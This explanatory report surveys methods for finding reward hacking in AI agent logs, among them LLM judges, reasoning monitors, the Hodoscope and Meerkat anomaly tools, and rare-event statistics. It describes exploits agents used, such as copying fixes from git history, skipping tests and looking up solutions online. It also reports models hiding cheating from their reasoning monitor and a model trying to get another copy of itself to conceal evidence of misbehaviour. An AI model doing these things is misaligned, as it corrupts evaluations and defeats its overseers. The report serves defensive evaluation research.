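In 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. It had thousands of logs, which is more manageable than a million. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For every kind of cheating it reports, each model gives a reason, the numbers of the relevant messages, and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

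People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. The table shows the counts.

| Benchmark | Task | Successful cheating that CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair bugs in real software | 2 cases by o3, which read a newer version of the code; 5 by o4-mini, whose changes passed the tests without repairing the bug |
| Cybench | Solve security puzzles by finding a secret text | 3 cases by GPT-5 and 1 by o3, which found solutions online |
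| CVE-Bench | Exploit a specific software vulnerability | Several cases by five models, which produced the required effect in another way |

The SWE-bench Verified figures come from 2,490 logs, one attempt by each of five models at 498 tasks. Even a flagger with a 5% false positive rate would raise only about 125 false alarms on a set this size, so people can check them all. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases. The CVE-Bench cases were concentrated in a few tasks with a loophole that several models found, much like the flawed task in the sampling example.

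Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret text, and some did so in most of their attempts at the benchmark, but no guess was right. A flagger that marks every attempt to cheat would make it hard for reviewers to find the few that earned a passing score. CAISI had its judges add a separate mark when cheating led directly to a solution, so reviewers can read those cases first.

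CAISI recommends starting with judges that flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People then read the flags and narrow the judges' instructions. Disagreements between judges show where a rule is unclear. Giving the judges the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on security puzzles, where an unusual route may be legitimate. Clearer rules in the task instructions also reduced false alarms.

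This advice suits a flagger still in development, when missing a whole type of exploit is worse than reading some extra flags. On a million trajectories, a judge that flags too readily would be useless without a later stage that cuts the list. A team could develop the judge's instructions on a few thousand trajectories and tighten them before screening the full run. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that describes this kind of process, with examples in Inspect Scout, an open-source program for analysing transcripts.

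### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge can read that reasoning as well as the actions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports how much this helped during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. GPT-4o, a weaker model, screened that model's coding attempts as it trained.

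The agent found two exploits that worked in almost every task. In one, it ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other, it raised an error that made the testing software skip them. A judge given the agent's reasoning and actions caught 95% of these cases, while a judge given only the actions and outputs caught 60%. The researchers could measure this because a simple text search reliably finds both exploits once someone knows what to search for. A judge can detect an exploit from a general description, and a rule like this search can then find the remaining cases with almost no compute.

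The 95% sensitivity applies to two exploits that had already become common. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people would soon have noticed them without a judge, and their staff spotted one at the same time as the judge did. The judge also caught exploits that worked only in particular tasks, such as recovering the reference solution from leftover files. These are closer to the rare exploits in the running example, but Baker and colleagues report no sensitivity for them because nobody knew how many there were.

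Baker and colleagues also warned against using the judge's verdict on the reasoning as part of the reward. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, doing so reduced cheating at first, but with further training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A judge would then have to detect the cheating from the actions alone.

Later evidence on reasoning traces is mixed. On MALT, hiding the reasoning from the judge made a clear difference for sandbagging but little difference for reward hacking, which is usually visible in the code an agent writes. However, only a few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat. AISI counts actions outside the permitted scope of a task as cheating. According to CyberScoop, the models were three versions of GPT-5,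 from 5.4 to 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. They often did not reason about the cheating beforehand and did not reliably admit to it when asked. A judge that relies mainly on the reasoning would probably miss many such cases, so it is not safe to plan around the 95% figure from 2025.

In June, METR (2026) found a more open kind of cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

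These detections greatly changed the result of the evaluation. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Counting the detected cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Each cheating run that a flagger misses counts as a success, so even a few misses on the longest tasks can raise the estimate considerably.

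METR was reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see and that OpenAI had detected related incidents in its internal use of the model. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasons that the same monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies, but it also acknowledges a weakness in this argument. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may have learned to avoid detection, and an evaluation before release can't show whether it has.

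### Screening during training at AI laboratories

The OpenAI run that Baker and colleagues describe shows that a lab can screen a frontier model's coding attempts during training and repair the tasks it exploits. Anthropic appears to do something similar. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a second-hand summary of 13 Anthropic model cards up to April 2026, reports that the company has repeatedly used its best current model to monitor the next model's training trajectories.

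Laboratories have also scanned old training data for other problems. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built a system to find cases where models that help set the reward had seen the agent's reasoning, and that it found some in the training of recent models. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models, including Mythos. These mistakes are relevant to Baker's warning because a grader that sees the reasoning can teach a model to leave things out of it. They also complicate METR's reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol, which rests partly on OpenAI's policy of not training against the reasoning.

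It is harder to establish how well laboratories' screening works. Gabor and colleagues object that Anthropic's 2025 system cards for Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reveal very little about the classifiers that detect reward hacking and give no data on their accuracy. An outsider would need the false positive rate and the number of flags that people read. Without these figures, an outsider who is told that a laboratory screens every trajectory cannot tell whether the screen puts 80 exploits in a list of 500 flags or in a list of 50,000, where people who read 500 have a 45% chance of finding none.

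## Flagging unusual behaviour to find unknown exploits

An LLM judge can overlook an exploit that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a case from the bug-repair benchmark SWE-bench in which an agent ran `git log` to retrieve the programmer's fix from the project's later commits. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether this action was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the exploit and asked again, it flagged the action.

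Testing one model on one action doesn't show how often judges make this mistake. The model also saw the command without the rest of the trajectory, and most uses of `git log` are legitimate. But the researchers could write the second prompt only because someone had already found the exploit.

Anomaly flagging does not require a description of the exploit in advance. A program flags behaviour that differs from a comparison set, and a person decides whether the difference is an exploit. Deshpande and colleagues trace this framing of exploit detection to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022).

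### How Hodoscope builds its map

The program Hodoscope compares groups of trajectories, such as those from several models on the same benchmark or from one model on two versions of a task. It splits each trajectory into actions, each a single tool call such as a shell command or a file edit. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason.

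The summaries leave out the names of files, functions and projects. If an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, the summary should be that it read a range of lines from a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. The same action in another project should get nearly the same summary. Otherwise, actions would cluster by project instead of by what the agent was doing.

An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A method called t-SNE then places the actions on a two-dimensional map, where similar ones lie close together. To keep the largest group from dominating the layout, the program repeats actions from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. It removes the copies before the next step.

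For each group, the program estimates how densely its actions fill every part of the map. With K groups, the density difference for group g at point x is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (sum of the other groups' densities at x)/(K − 1)

where f_g(x) is the density of group g. Each density describes how a group's own actions are distributed, so a group doesn't stand out merely because it has more of them. The map shows areas with a positive difference in red, and a reviewer can click on a point to read the action.

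Hodoscope can also produce a reading list for each group. The action with the highest density difference comes first. For each later place, the program picks the action with the highest value of

weight for the density difference × distance to the nearest action already picked

The distance term stops the list from filling up with near-identical actions from one cluster.

Most of the cost comes from the summaries. Zhong and colleagues put it at about $35 for 11,855 actions of roughly 11,000 characters each. At the same price per character, the million trajectories in the running example would cost about $270,000, close to the $250,000 estimated for a judge that reads them in full. Cheaper models from 2024 worked about as well in the tests, so the cost could be lower.

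### The exploit in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes code from real software libraries and has agents rewrite it. The original code was still in the Git history, so an agent could copy it from there. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on the benchmark and noticed a cluster of Git-history commands that stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. A few of those actions were enough to show what the agent was doing. The maintainers then removed the history and rescored the affected models.

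| Model | Score before | Score after | Tasks lost, if there were 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2 |

The last column is inferred from the scores, which are all multiples of one sixteenth. If there were 16 tasks, a loss of two could partly be chance. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger, because its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy the code.

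Finding this previously unknown flaw took less than ten minutes of human review. But the exploit was not rare: it accounted for 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions, so someone who opened that model's trajectories at random would soon have found it too.

Two further experiments used known exploits. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original versions and found separate clusters for editing tests, adding special cases and storing hidden state to satisfy the tests. The other experiment compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others on SWE-bench. Outdated software images had left future commits in iQuest's working directory, and its `git log` commands formed a visible cluster.

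### Reaching the first exploit sooner

To measure the reduction in review time, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first exploit. They identified exploits with simple rules, such as counting any edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench. The ranks below are averages over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
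|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of actions that count as exploits | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Expected rank in random order | 6 | 89 | 30 |
| Measured rank in random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Outlier detection with HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |

If K of N actions are exploits, the first exploit in a random order has an average rank of (N + 1)/(K + 1), or about 1/p, where p here is the share of actions that are exploits. The measured ranks agree with this. For iQuest, the paper also gives a share of 2.0%, which would put the first exploit near rank 50. That share counts only `git log`, while the ranking rule also counted `git show`.

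Hodoscope reached the first exploit 6 to 23 times sooner than random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, the exploit formed such a dense cluster within its own group that ranking by density alone found it almost as quickly.

HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, did much worse on iQuest than random order, even though the researchers chose its settings using the known answers. They used it to rank actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters formed by the other models. Zhong and colleagues explain that this ranking can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a pattern concentrated in one group. Agents do many odd things once, so an exploit that appears only once would probably be hard to find among them.

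The reported ranks are somewhat favourable to Hodoscope, because they count only the list for the group known to contain the exploit. A reviewer of Commit0 who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect would have 15 lists to read, though the top four actions of each would total only 60. More seriously, for iQuest the rules counted every `git log` or `git show` as an exploit, including any that agents used for honest debugging. A reviewer who reads one such command on its own could dismiss it, as the judge did.

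The advantage over random order also shrinks further down the list. The top 20 actions contained an average of 5.6 exploits for Commit0 (compared with 3.3 in random order), 1.2 for ImpossibleBench (0.2) and 1.3 for iQuest (0.7). Hodoscope is designed to move on to other kinds of behaviour, so it is better suited to discovering an exploit than to collecting examples of it, for which a rule or a judge is more suitable.

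Giving a judge examples of the exploit doesn't always help, however. Zhong and colleagues added six actions found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several judges and tested the judges on ImpossibleBench. At a false positive rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's sensitivity rose from 36 to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86 to 58%. They suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on those exploits and neglect others. CAISI had better results when it gave its judges examples both of cheating and of behaviour that should not count as cheating. A team should test a judge again whenever its instructions change.

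### Comparing whole trajectories

A judge can also look for unusual behaviour by reading several trajectories together. Deshpande and colleagues tested this by giving six language models trajectories from their TRACE dataset, either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups.

This rate is not the share of hacks that the model found, although parts of the paper describe it that way. It is a macro F1 score. The F1 score for one class, such as hacked trajectories, is

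F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity/(precision + sensitivity)

and the macro F1 score is the average of the scores for hacked and honest trajectories. With TRACE's nearly even mix of the two, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%, and one that flagged trajectories by tossing a coin would score about 50%.

A judge that scores below 50% can still be useful. Claude Opus 4.5 also did poorly on single trajectories and missed most hacks, but everything it flagged was a hack. It improved the most in groups of ten, by 34 percentage points. These gains are hard to translate into numbers of exploits found, because the macro F1 score depends on the share of honest trajectories, which varied from 25 to 90% between group tests.

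The models were also better at naming the type of hack when a group contained more honest trajectories. This is encouraging for rare exploits, because a team has plenty of honest trajectories to compare them with. Increasing the group size from one to five helped more than increasing it from five to ten. TRACE's trajectories come from separately invented scenarios in more than 37 fields, so the comparison might work better in training, where a group could consist of attempts at the same task.

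Even a group of ten trajectories that is 90% honest still contains one hack. If a team divided the million trajectories in the running example into groups of ten, at most 100 of the 100,000 groups would contain an exploit. Tests in which every group contains a hack can't measure how often a judge would wrongly flag the oddest trajectory in a group of ten honest ones.

Some of the other results suggest that false alarms would be common. Three of the models all flagged the same 3.5% of TRACE's honest trajectories, which would mean about 35,000 false alarms per million honest trajectories. Requiring several models to agree may not help much, because different models agreed with each other on 91% of trajectories, about as often as one model agreed with itself when rerun.

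Models were good at identifying the type of exploit when the agent had tampered with tests, but poor at it when the agent had used leaked information or misused a tool. Copying a fix from later commits is probably also hard to identify.

### Meerkat's search through clusters

Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, present Meerkat, a system that combines clustering with a written description of what to look for, so it only partly relies on flagging anomalies. Its broad description of reward hacking covers agents that exploit shortcuts instead of solving the problem, and includes examples such as code that detects the tests.

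Meerkat represents each trajectory as a list of numbers and sorts similar trajectories into a hierarchy of clusters. An AI agent receives the description, the trajectories and the clusters. It scans the clusters, reads trajectories from suspicious ones and compares them with ordinary behaviour. It then scores each trajectory on how likely it is to be part of a violation.

To test this, Stein and colleagues built collections of 10 to 100 trajectories from ImpossibleBench and TRACE. The table shows average precision for the collections that contained hacks, with Qwen3.5 as the language model. Average precision is the precision at each hack's position in the ranking, averaged over the hacks. If a collection has one hack, average precision is 1 divided by that hack's rank. The judge in the comparison scored each trajectory separately.

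| Trajectories | Share with hacks | ImpossibleBench, Meerkat | ImpossibleBench, judge | TRACE, Meerkat | TRACE, judge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 4% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2–4% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1–5% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

On ImpossibleBench, Meerkat did better than the judge at every collection size, and larger collections didn't reduce its score. On TRACE, the two were about equal, and both did much worse with 100 trajectories than with 10. With the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, Meerkat's lead on ImpossibleBench was small and disappeared in the smallest collections. On TRACE, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.31. Clustering therefore didn't reliably prevent the search from getting worse as more honest trajectories were added.

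Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat, with Claude Opus 4.6, on 464 successful public runs of the CyBench security puzzles. They report that the agent cheated in 16 of them (3.4%), typically by looking up a published solution. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex spent about twenty turns trying to break a cipher, gave up, found someone else's solution online and ran it. Meerkat had also flagged 11 runs in which the agent tried and failed to cheat but solved the puzzle legitimately, and nine that were entirely legitimate.

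The Meerkat paper describes its 16 cases as about four times as many as earlier audits had found. The comparison is with the four cases CAISI found, but the two audits covered different runs. CAISI searched its own logs, while Meerkat's runs included newer models such as GPT-5.4. CAISI also doesn't report its total number of runs, so its four cases can't be converted into a rate. The higher count could come from a better search, more runs or models that cheat more often. Separating these explanations would require testing both methods on the same runs.

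The clearest discovery was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line. Stein and colleagues examined 364 successful runs from the highest-ranked entry. The entry's software gave the agent a file of project guidelines that contained the correct answers to at least two tasks, and nine runs used them. Of the models used to search the runs, Claude Opus 4.6 found both tasks, GPT-5.4 found one and GPT-5.4-mini found neither.

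All the successful runs of those two tasks in that entry used the supplied answer, so a reviewer who compared them only with each other would have seen nothing unusual. In the other runs, references to the guidelines were often innocent because the file also contained ordinary advice, such as installation instructions.

### Common exploits and unusual honest work

An exploit can be common. If every group uses it equally often, the density difference is zero, even if the exploit makes up a tenth of all actions. Huang and colleagues found a task on which every model tested built its own evaluation and graded itself, so comparing those models would give little or no signal. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It also affects Meerkat, whose instructions to its agent include "If nothing stands out, then there may not be any failure."

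The result depends on which groups the team compares. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the type of task explained much more of the variation in hacking than the model did. Agents hacked in 30.5% of runs on research-pipeline tasks but only 2.9% of runs on other tasks. For exploits like these, comparing tasks would probably be more useful than comparing models. During a training run, a team could also compare recent trajectories with earlier ones, which would reveal an exploit that had become more common but not one that was equally common in both sets.

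An exploit can also look like honest work. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 exploit trajectories, includes a test of GPT-5.4 as a judge. At a false positive rate of 5%, its sensitivity fell from 82% to 44% when the researchers removed the agents' commentary and left only actions and results. In another version, they rewrote the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and detection declined most for exploits that resemble legitimate work, such as simplifying an algorithm. A map of action summaries would probably have the same difficulty as the judge, because an exploit and an honest action with matching summaries would appear in the same place.

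Unusual behaviour is not necessarily an exploit. A model may just debug differently. CAISI saw agents consult FactorDB, an online database of factored numbers, on cryptography puzzles and considered it legitimate. It also found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed future commits on SWE-bench Verified, but never the reference solution to the bug it was repairing. A flagger would be right to mark these commands as unusual, but a person would still have to read what the agent saw and did next.

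CAISI suggests flagging successful solutions that differ from the intended one. This comparison works on a single trajectory rather than a cluster, so it could catch an exploit that occurs only once, but it would miss an agent that copied the reference solution exactly. For models already in use, OpenAI describes having a reasoning model look for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, but automated training tasks usually have no user reactions to check.

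### One hundred exploits in 264 million actions

Anomaly flagging could be most useful for exploits that are too rare for random sampling to find, but the tests described here don't show that it can find them. In the Hodoscope test where exploits were rarest, they made up 1.1% of actions, and someone reading actions at random needed to read only 91 to find the first one. In Meerkat's tests, hacks made up at least 1% of each hacked collection. Flagging found exploits sooner than random sampling in these tests, but random sampling would also have found them with modest effort.

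In the running example, 0.01% of trajectories contain the exploit. If each trajectory has 264 actions and each exploit takes one action, 100 of the 264 million actions are exploits. The lowest share of exploit actions in Hodoscope's tests is about 30,000 times higher.

At this prevalence, reviewers reading trajectories in random order would find the first exploit after about 9,900 on average. If we optimistically assume that Hodoscope's reductions in review effort still applied, a 23-fold reduction would lower this to about 430, within the limit of 500, but a sixfold reduction would lower it only to about 1,650. There is good reason to doubt that either reduction would hold, because Zhong and colleagues warn that an exploit in very few trajectories may not form a visible cluster.

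Suppose a team compares the run with another of the same size that has no exploits. By a rough calculation, an evenly filled map of 264 million actions, smoothed by Hodoscope's rule, would have about 2,000 distinguishable regions. Each would contain about 132,000 honest actions from each run. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 500, so adding 100 exploits to one region would not make it stand out.

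A map with a million distinguishable regions would have only 264 honest actions per region from each run. The two runs' counts for a region would typically differ by about 23 by chance, so 100 extra actions in one region would be noticeable. But this works only if all the exploits land in the same region and few honest actions do. Hodoscope's summaries remove details so that similar actions cluster together, which could put actions that read the future fix in the same region as millions of honest actions that read Git history. The two runs would also differ in many harmless ways, and a finer map would show more of those differences.

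Running the program on a small sample doesn't solve this, because the flagger can't mark an exploit that isn't in the sample. Hodoscope's three tests covered about 63,000 actions in total, equivalent to roughly 240 trajectories in the running example. A random sample of 240 trajectories has a 2.4% chance of containing at least one exploit.

The exploit should be easier to find if it is concentrated in one task. Suppose the run has 1,000 tasks with 1,000 attempts each, and all 100 trajectories with the exploit come from the same task. Then 10% of that task's trajectories contain the exploit, which is as high a share as in Meerkat's smallest collections. A team could search each task separately, comparing the task's trajectories with those from similar tasks or from an earlier checkpoint.

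Reading Hodoscope's top four actions for each task would mean reading 4,000 actions. At two and a half minutes each, the pace of an 11-hour read, this would take about 170 hours, far less than the 5,500 hours in the review budget. However, the exploit would make up only about 0.04% of the task's actions, roughly a thirtieth of the lowest share in Hodoscope's tests. A team could check whether the method works when exploits are that rare by planting known ones in one task and seeing where Hodoscope ranks them.

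## Estimating exploits too rare to appear in the sample

In the running example, reviewers who read 500 random trajectories will probably find no exploits. They can use three statistical methods to draw conclusions about exploits missing from the sample, but each method relies on an assumption that they can't confirm from the sample.

Good–Turing estimation infers the share of unseen exploit types from the types that reviewers saw exactly once. It assumes that reviewers recognise every type and sort them consistently. Extreme-value forecasting measures the small chance of an exploit on some tasks and extrapolates to riskier ones, assuming that tested and untested tasks come from the same distribution. Importance sampling uses a version of the model altered to exploit more often, then corrects for the alteration. It assumes that the altered model reaches exploits in the same ways as the original.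 EleutherAI tried importance sampling on coding exploits in 2026, and its first estimate was about 100,000 times too low.

### Types that reviewers have seen once

Suppose reviewers sort the exploits they find into types, such as deleting tests or copying a later fix. If f types appear exactly once among n random trajectories, then

chance that the next trajectory shows a new type ≈ f/n

Two such types in 500 reads give an estimate of 0.4%, so about 4,000 of the million trajectories would contain a type of exploit that the reviewers haven't seen. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

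A type with prevalence p has probability p(1 − p)^n of being absent from n reads and then appearing in the next one. Its probability of appearing exactly once in n reads is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which gives p(1 − p)^(n − 1) when divided by n. These differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare type. Summing over all types gives the rule, whatever the number of types and their prevalences. On average, the estimate is too high by less than 1/n.

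In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It gave six different answers, three of them only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%. In their model of all possible answers, the true figure was 21%. The match is partly luck, because the estimate would have been 27% if four answers had appeared only once, and 13% if two had.

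An estimate from two types in 500 reads is just as fragile. At 95% confidence, a count of two is compatible with a long-run average from 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the chance of a new type between about 0.05% and 1.4%. The unseen share also varies from sample to sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a general bound of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that this share exceeds its average by ε, where n is the number of reads. With 500 reads, the bound falls to 5% only when ε is 7.7 percentage points, which is too loose to help with an estimate of 0.4%.

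The estimate depends on how reviewers define a type of exploit. Suppose one agent copied the fix from a later commit and another copied it from a newer release of the package. If reviewers treat these as two types, the estimate is 0.4%. If they treat both as "copying the fix", they have seen one type twice, and the estimate is zero. A team should therefore define its categories before counting.

Good–Turing also gives only a total. The 4,000 trajectories could contain one unseen type or thousands, and the method doesn't describe any of them. It leaves out types that reviewers can't recognise, because reviewers never count them.

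### When reviewers have found nothing

If the team finds no exploits in the 500 trajectories it reads, f and the estimate are both zero. The team then has to use the zero-find bound of 0.6%.

Suppose all 100 exploits in the running example are of one type. In 95.1% of samples, reviewers miss that type entirely and estimate the unseen share as zero. In 4.8%, they find exactly one exploit and estimate 0.2%, although no types remain unseen. Averaged over many samples, the estimate is 0.0095%, which equals the average unseen share. But a team has only one sample, and almost any sample gives a wrong estimate.

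Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when types seen once make up much of what the sample covers. It doesn't solve this problem, because with their published settings it would raise an estimate of 0.4% to about 0.42% and leave an estimate of zero unchanged.

A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new types further reading would reveal. If reviewers have seen f₁ types once, f₂ types twice and so on, and then read t times as many trajectories again,

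expected new types = t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

Suppose reviewers have read 500 trajectories and seen two exploit types once and one type twice. The formula gives one new type for another 500 reads, zero for another 1,000, and minus three for another 1,500. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula can become unstable once the new sample is larger than the old one. The unread part of the run is 1,999 times as large as the sample, so the formula can't predict how many new types it contains.

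### Forecasting the riskiest task

Extreme-value methods need a probability for each task instead of a yes or no for each trajectory. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents an extreme-value method for queries to a deployed model. It uses a test set of m queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of a much larger set of n queries is to produce a given behaviour.

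1. Draw m queries at random from the same distribution as the queries expected in deployment.
2. For each query, measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability.

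If the line is straight, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again, the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and another such step gives 1.7% for 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.03%, so a tenfold difference in one measurement changes the forecast about fiftyfold. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

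Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. They report that 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time.

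They also forecast the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, which is closer to what a training team wants to know. With 1,000 test queries and up to 500,000 in deployment, these forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. An exploit has no fixed wording, so a team would have to run each task many times and count the exploits. In a smaller test that also relied on repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Running 1,000 training tasks 100 times each would produce 100,000 trajectories. At the prevalence in the running example, these would contain about ten exploits, barely enough to fit the line even if each came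 from a different task.

A program would have to recognise those exploits, so the method can cover untested tasks but only for exploits that someone has already described. It also assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. Even without such a shift, the estimate could fail on training tasks. If a developer left the answer file in one task out of 10,000, the exploit rates on 1,000 intact tasks would not reveal it.

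### Sampling from a model that exploits more often

Importance sampling uses one model's outputs to estimate how often another model does something. A team alters a copy of the model to exploit more often, samples n trajectories from the copy, and gives each exploit a weight.

estimated prevalence = (1/n) × sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the exploits found

P(y) is the probability that the original model produces trajectory y, and Q(y) is the probability that the altered model does. Statisticians call the altered model's distribution the proposal.

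Suppose the original model exploits in 0.01% of trajectories and the altered one in 20%, with every exploiting trajectory 2,000 times as likely as before. Each exploit has a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 trajectories from the altered model would contain about 100 exploits, so the estimate would be (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 0.01%. Its typical error would be about 9% of the true rate. Reaching the same accuracy with the original model would take about 1.25 million trajectories.

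The calculation goes wrong if the altered model usually reaches the exploit by a route that the original model rarely takes. Suppose the original model reaches it by accident in 0.009% of trajectories and on purpose in 0.001%, for a true rate of 0.01%, while the altered model does so on purpose in 20% and by accident in 0.001%. A sample of 500 from the altered model will almost always contain only deliberate exploits, and the estimate will be about 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate. About once in 200 samples, an accidental exploit will appear with a weight of 9, and the estimate will jump to 1.8%, 180 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, so the method is unbiased, but a team that uses it once will nearly always get an underestimate.

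The team would see no sign of the problem in the usual sample, because the deliberate exploits all have similar weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that measures of how stable the weights are can look good even when the altered model misses most of the ways in which the original produces the event.

### Earlier uses on agents and chatbots

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind applied the method to reinforcement-learning agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They studied a simulated car that could crash and a simulated humanoid that could fall. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, which left too few falls to learn from. The researchers trained a program to predict failures from the starting conditions, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the agent. They then tested the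 final agent on the starting conditions the program rated most dangerous.

This found a first failure with 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 14 times fewer episodes for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. The reduction was smaller because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing, whereas one dangerous start is enough to find a failure.

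The approach depends on weaker agents failing in much the same ways as the final agent. Rewarded exploits usually become more common during training, so an early checkpoint would be a poor source of examples. A team would need a later checkpoint or a copy of the agent trained to exploit the reward.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made such copies of chatbots in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference to its activity as it wrote, which made harmful answers more likely. To keep the copy close to the original, they could blend the two models' predictions or switch to the original after the first few words. They weighted the harmful answers by P(y)/Q(y), as in the formula above.

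Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, the same prevalence and budget as in the running example. The check doesn't cover much lower probabilities, because the direct estimates used 10,000 samples per query and the main comparison excluded queries with no harmful answer among those samples.

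The same study shows why an estimate for one query or task is a poor guide to others. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question put to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.15% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The lower estimate is too small to confirm by direct sampling.

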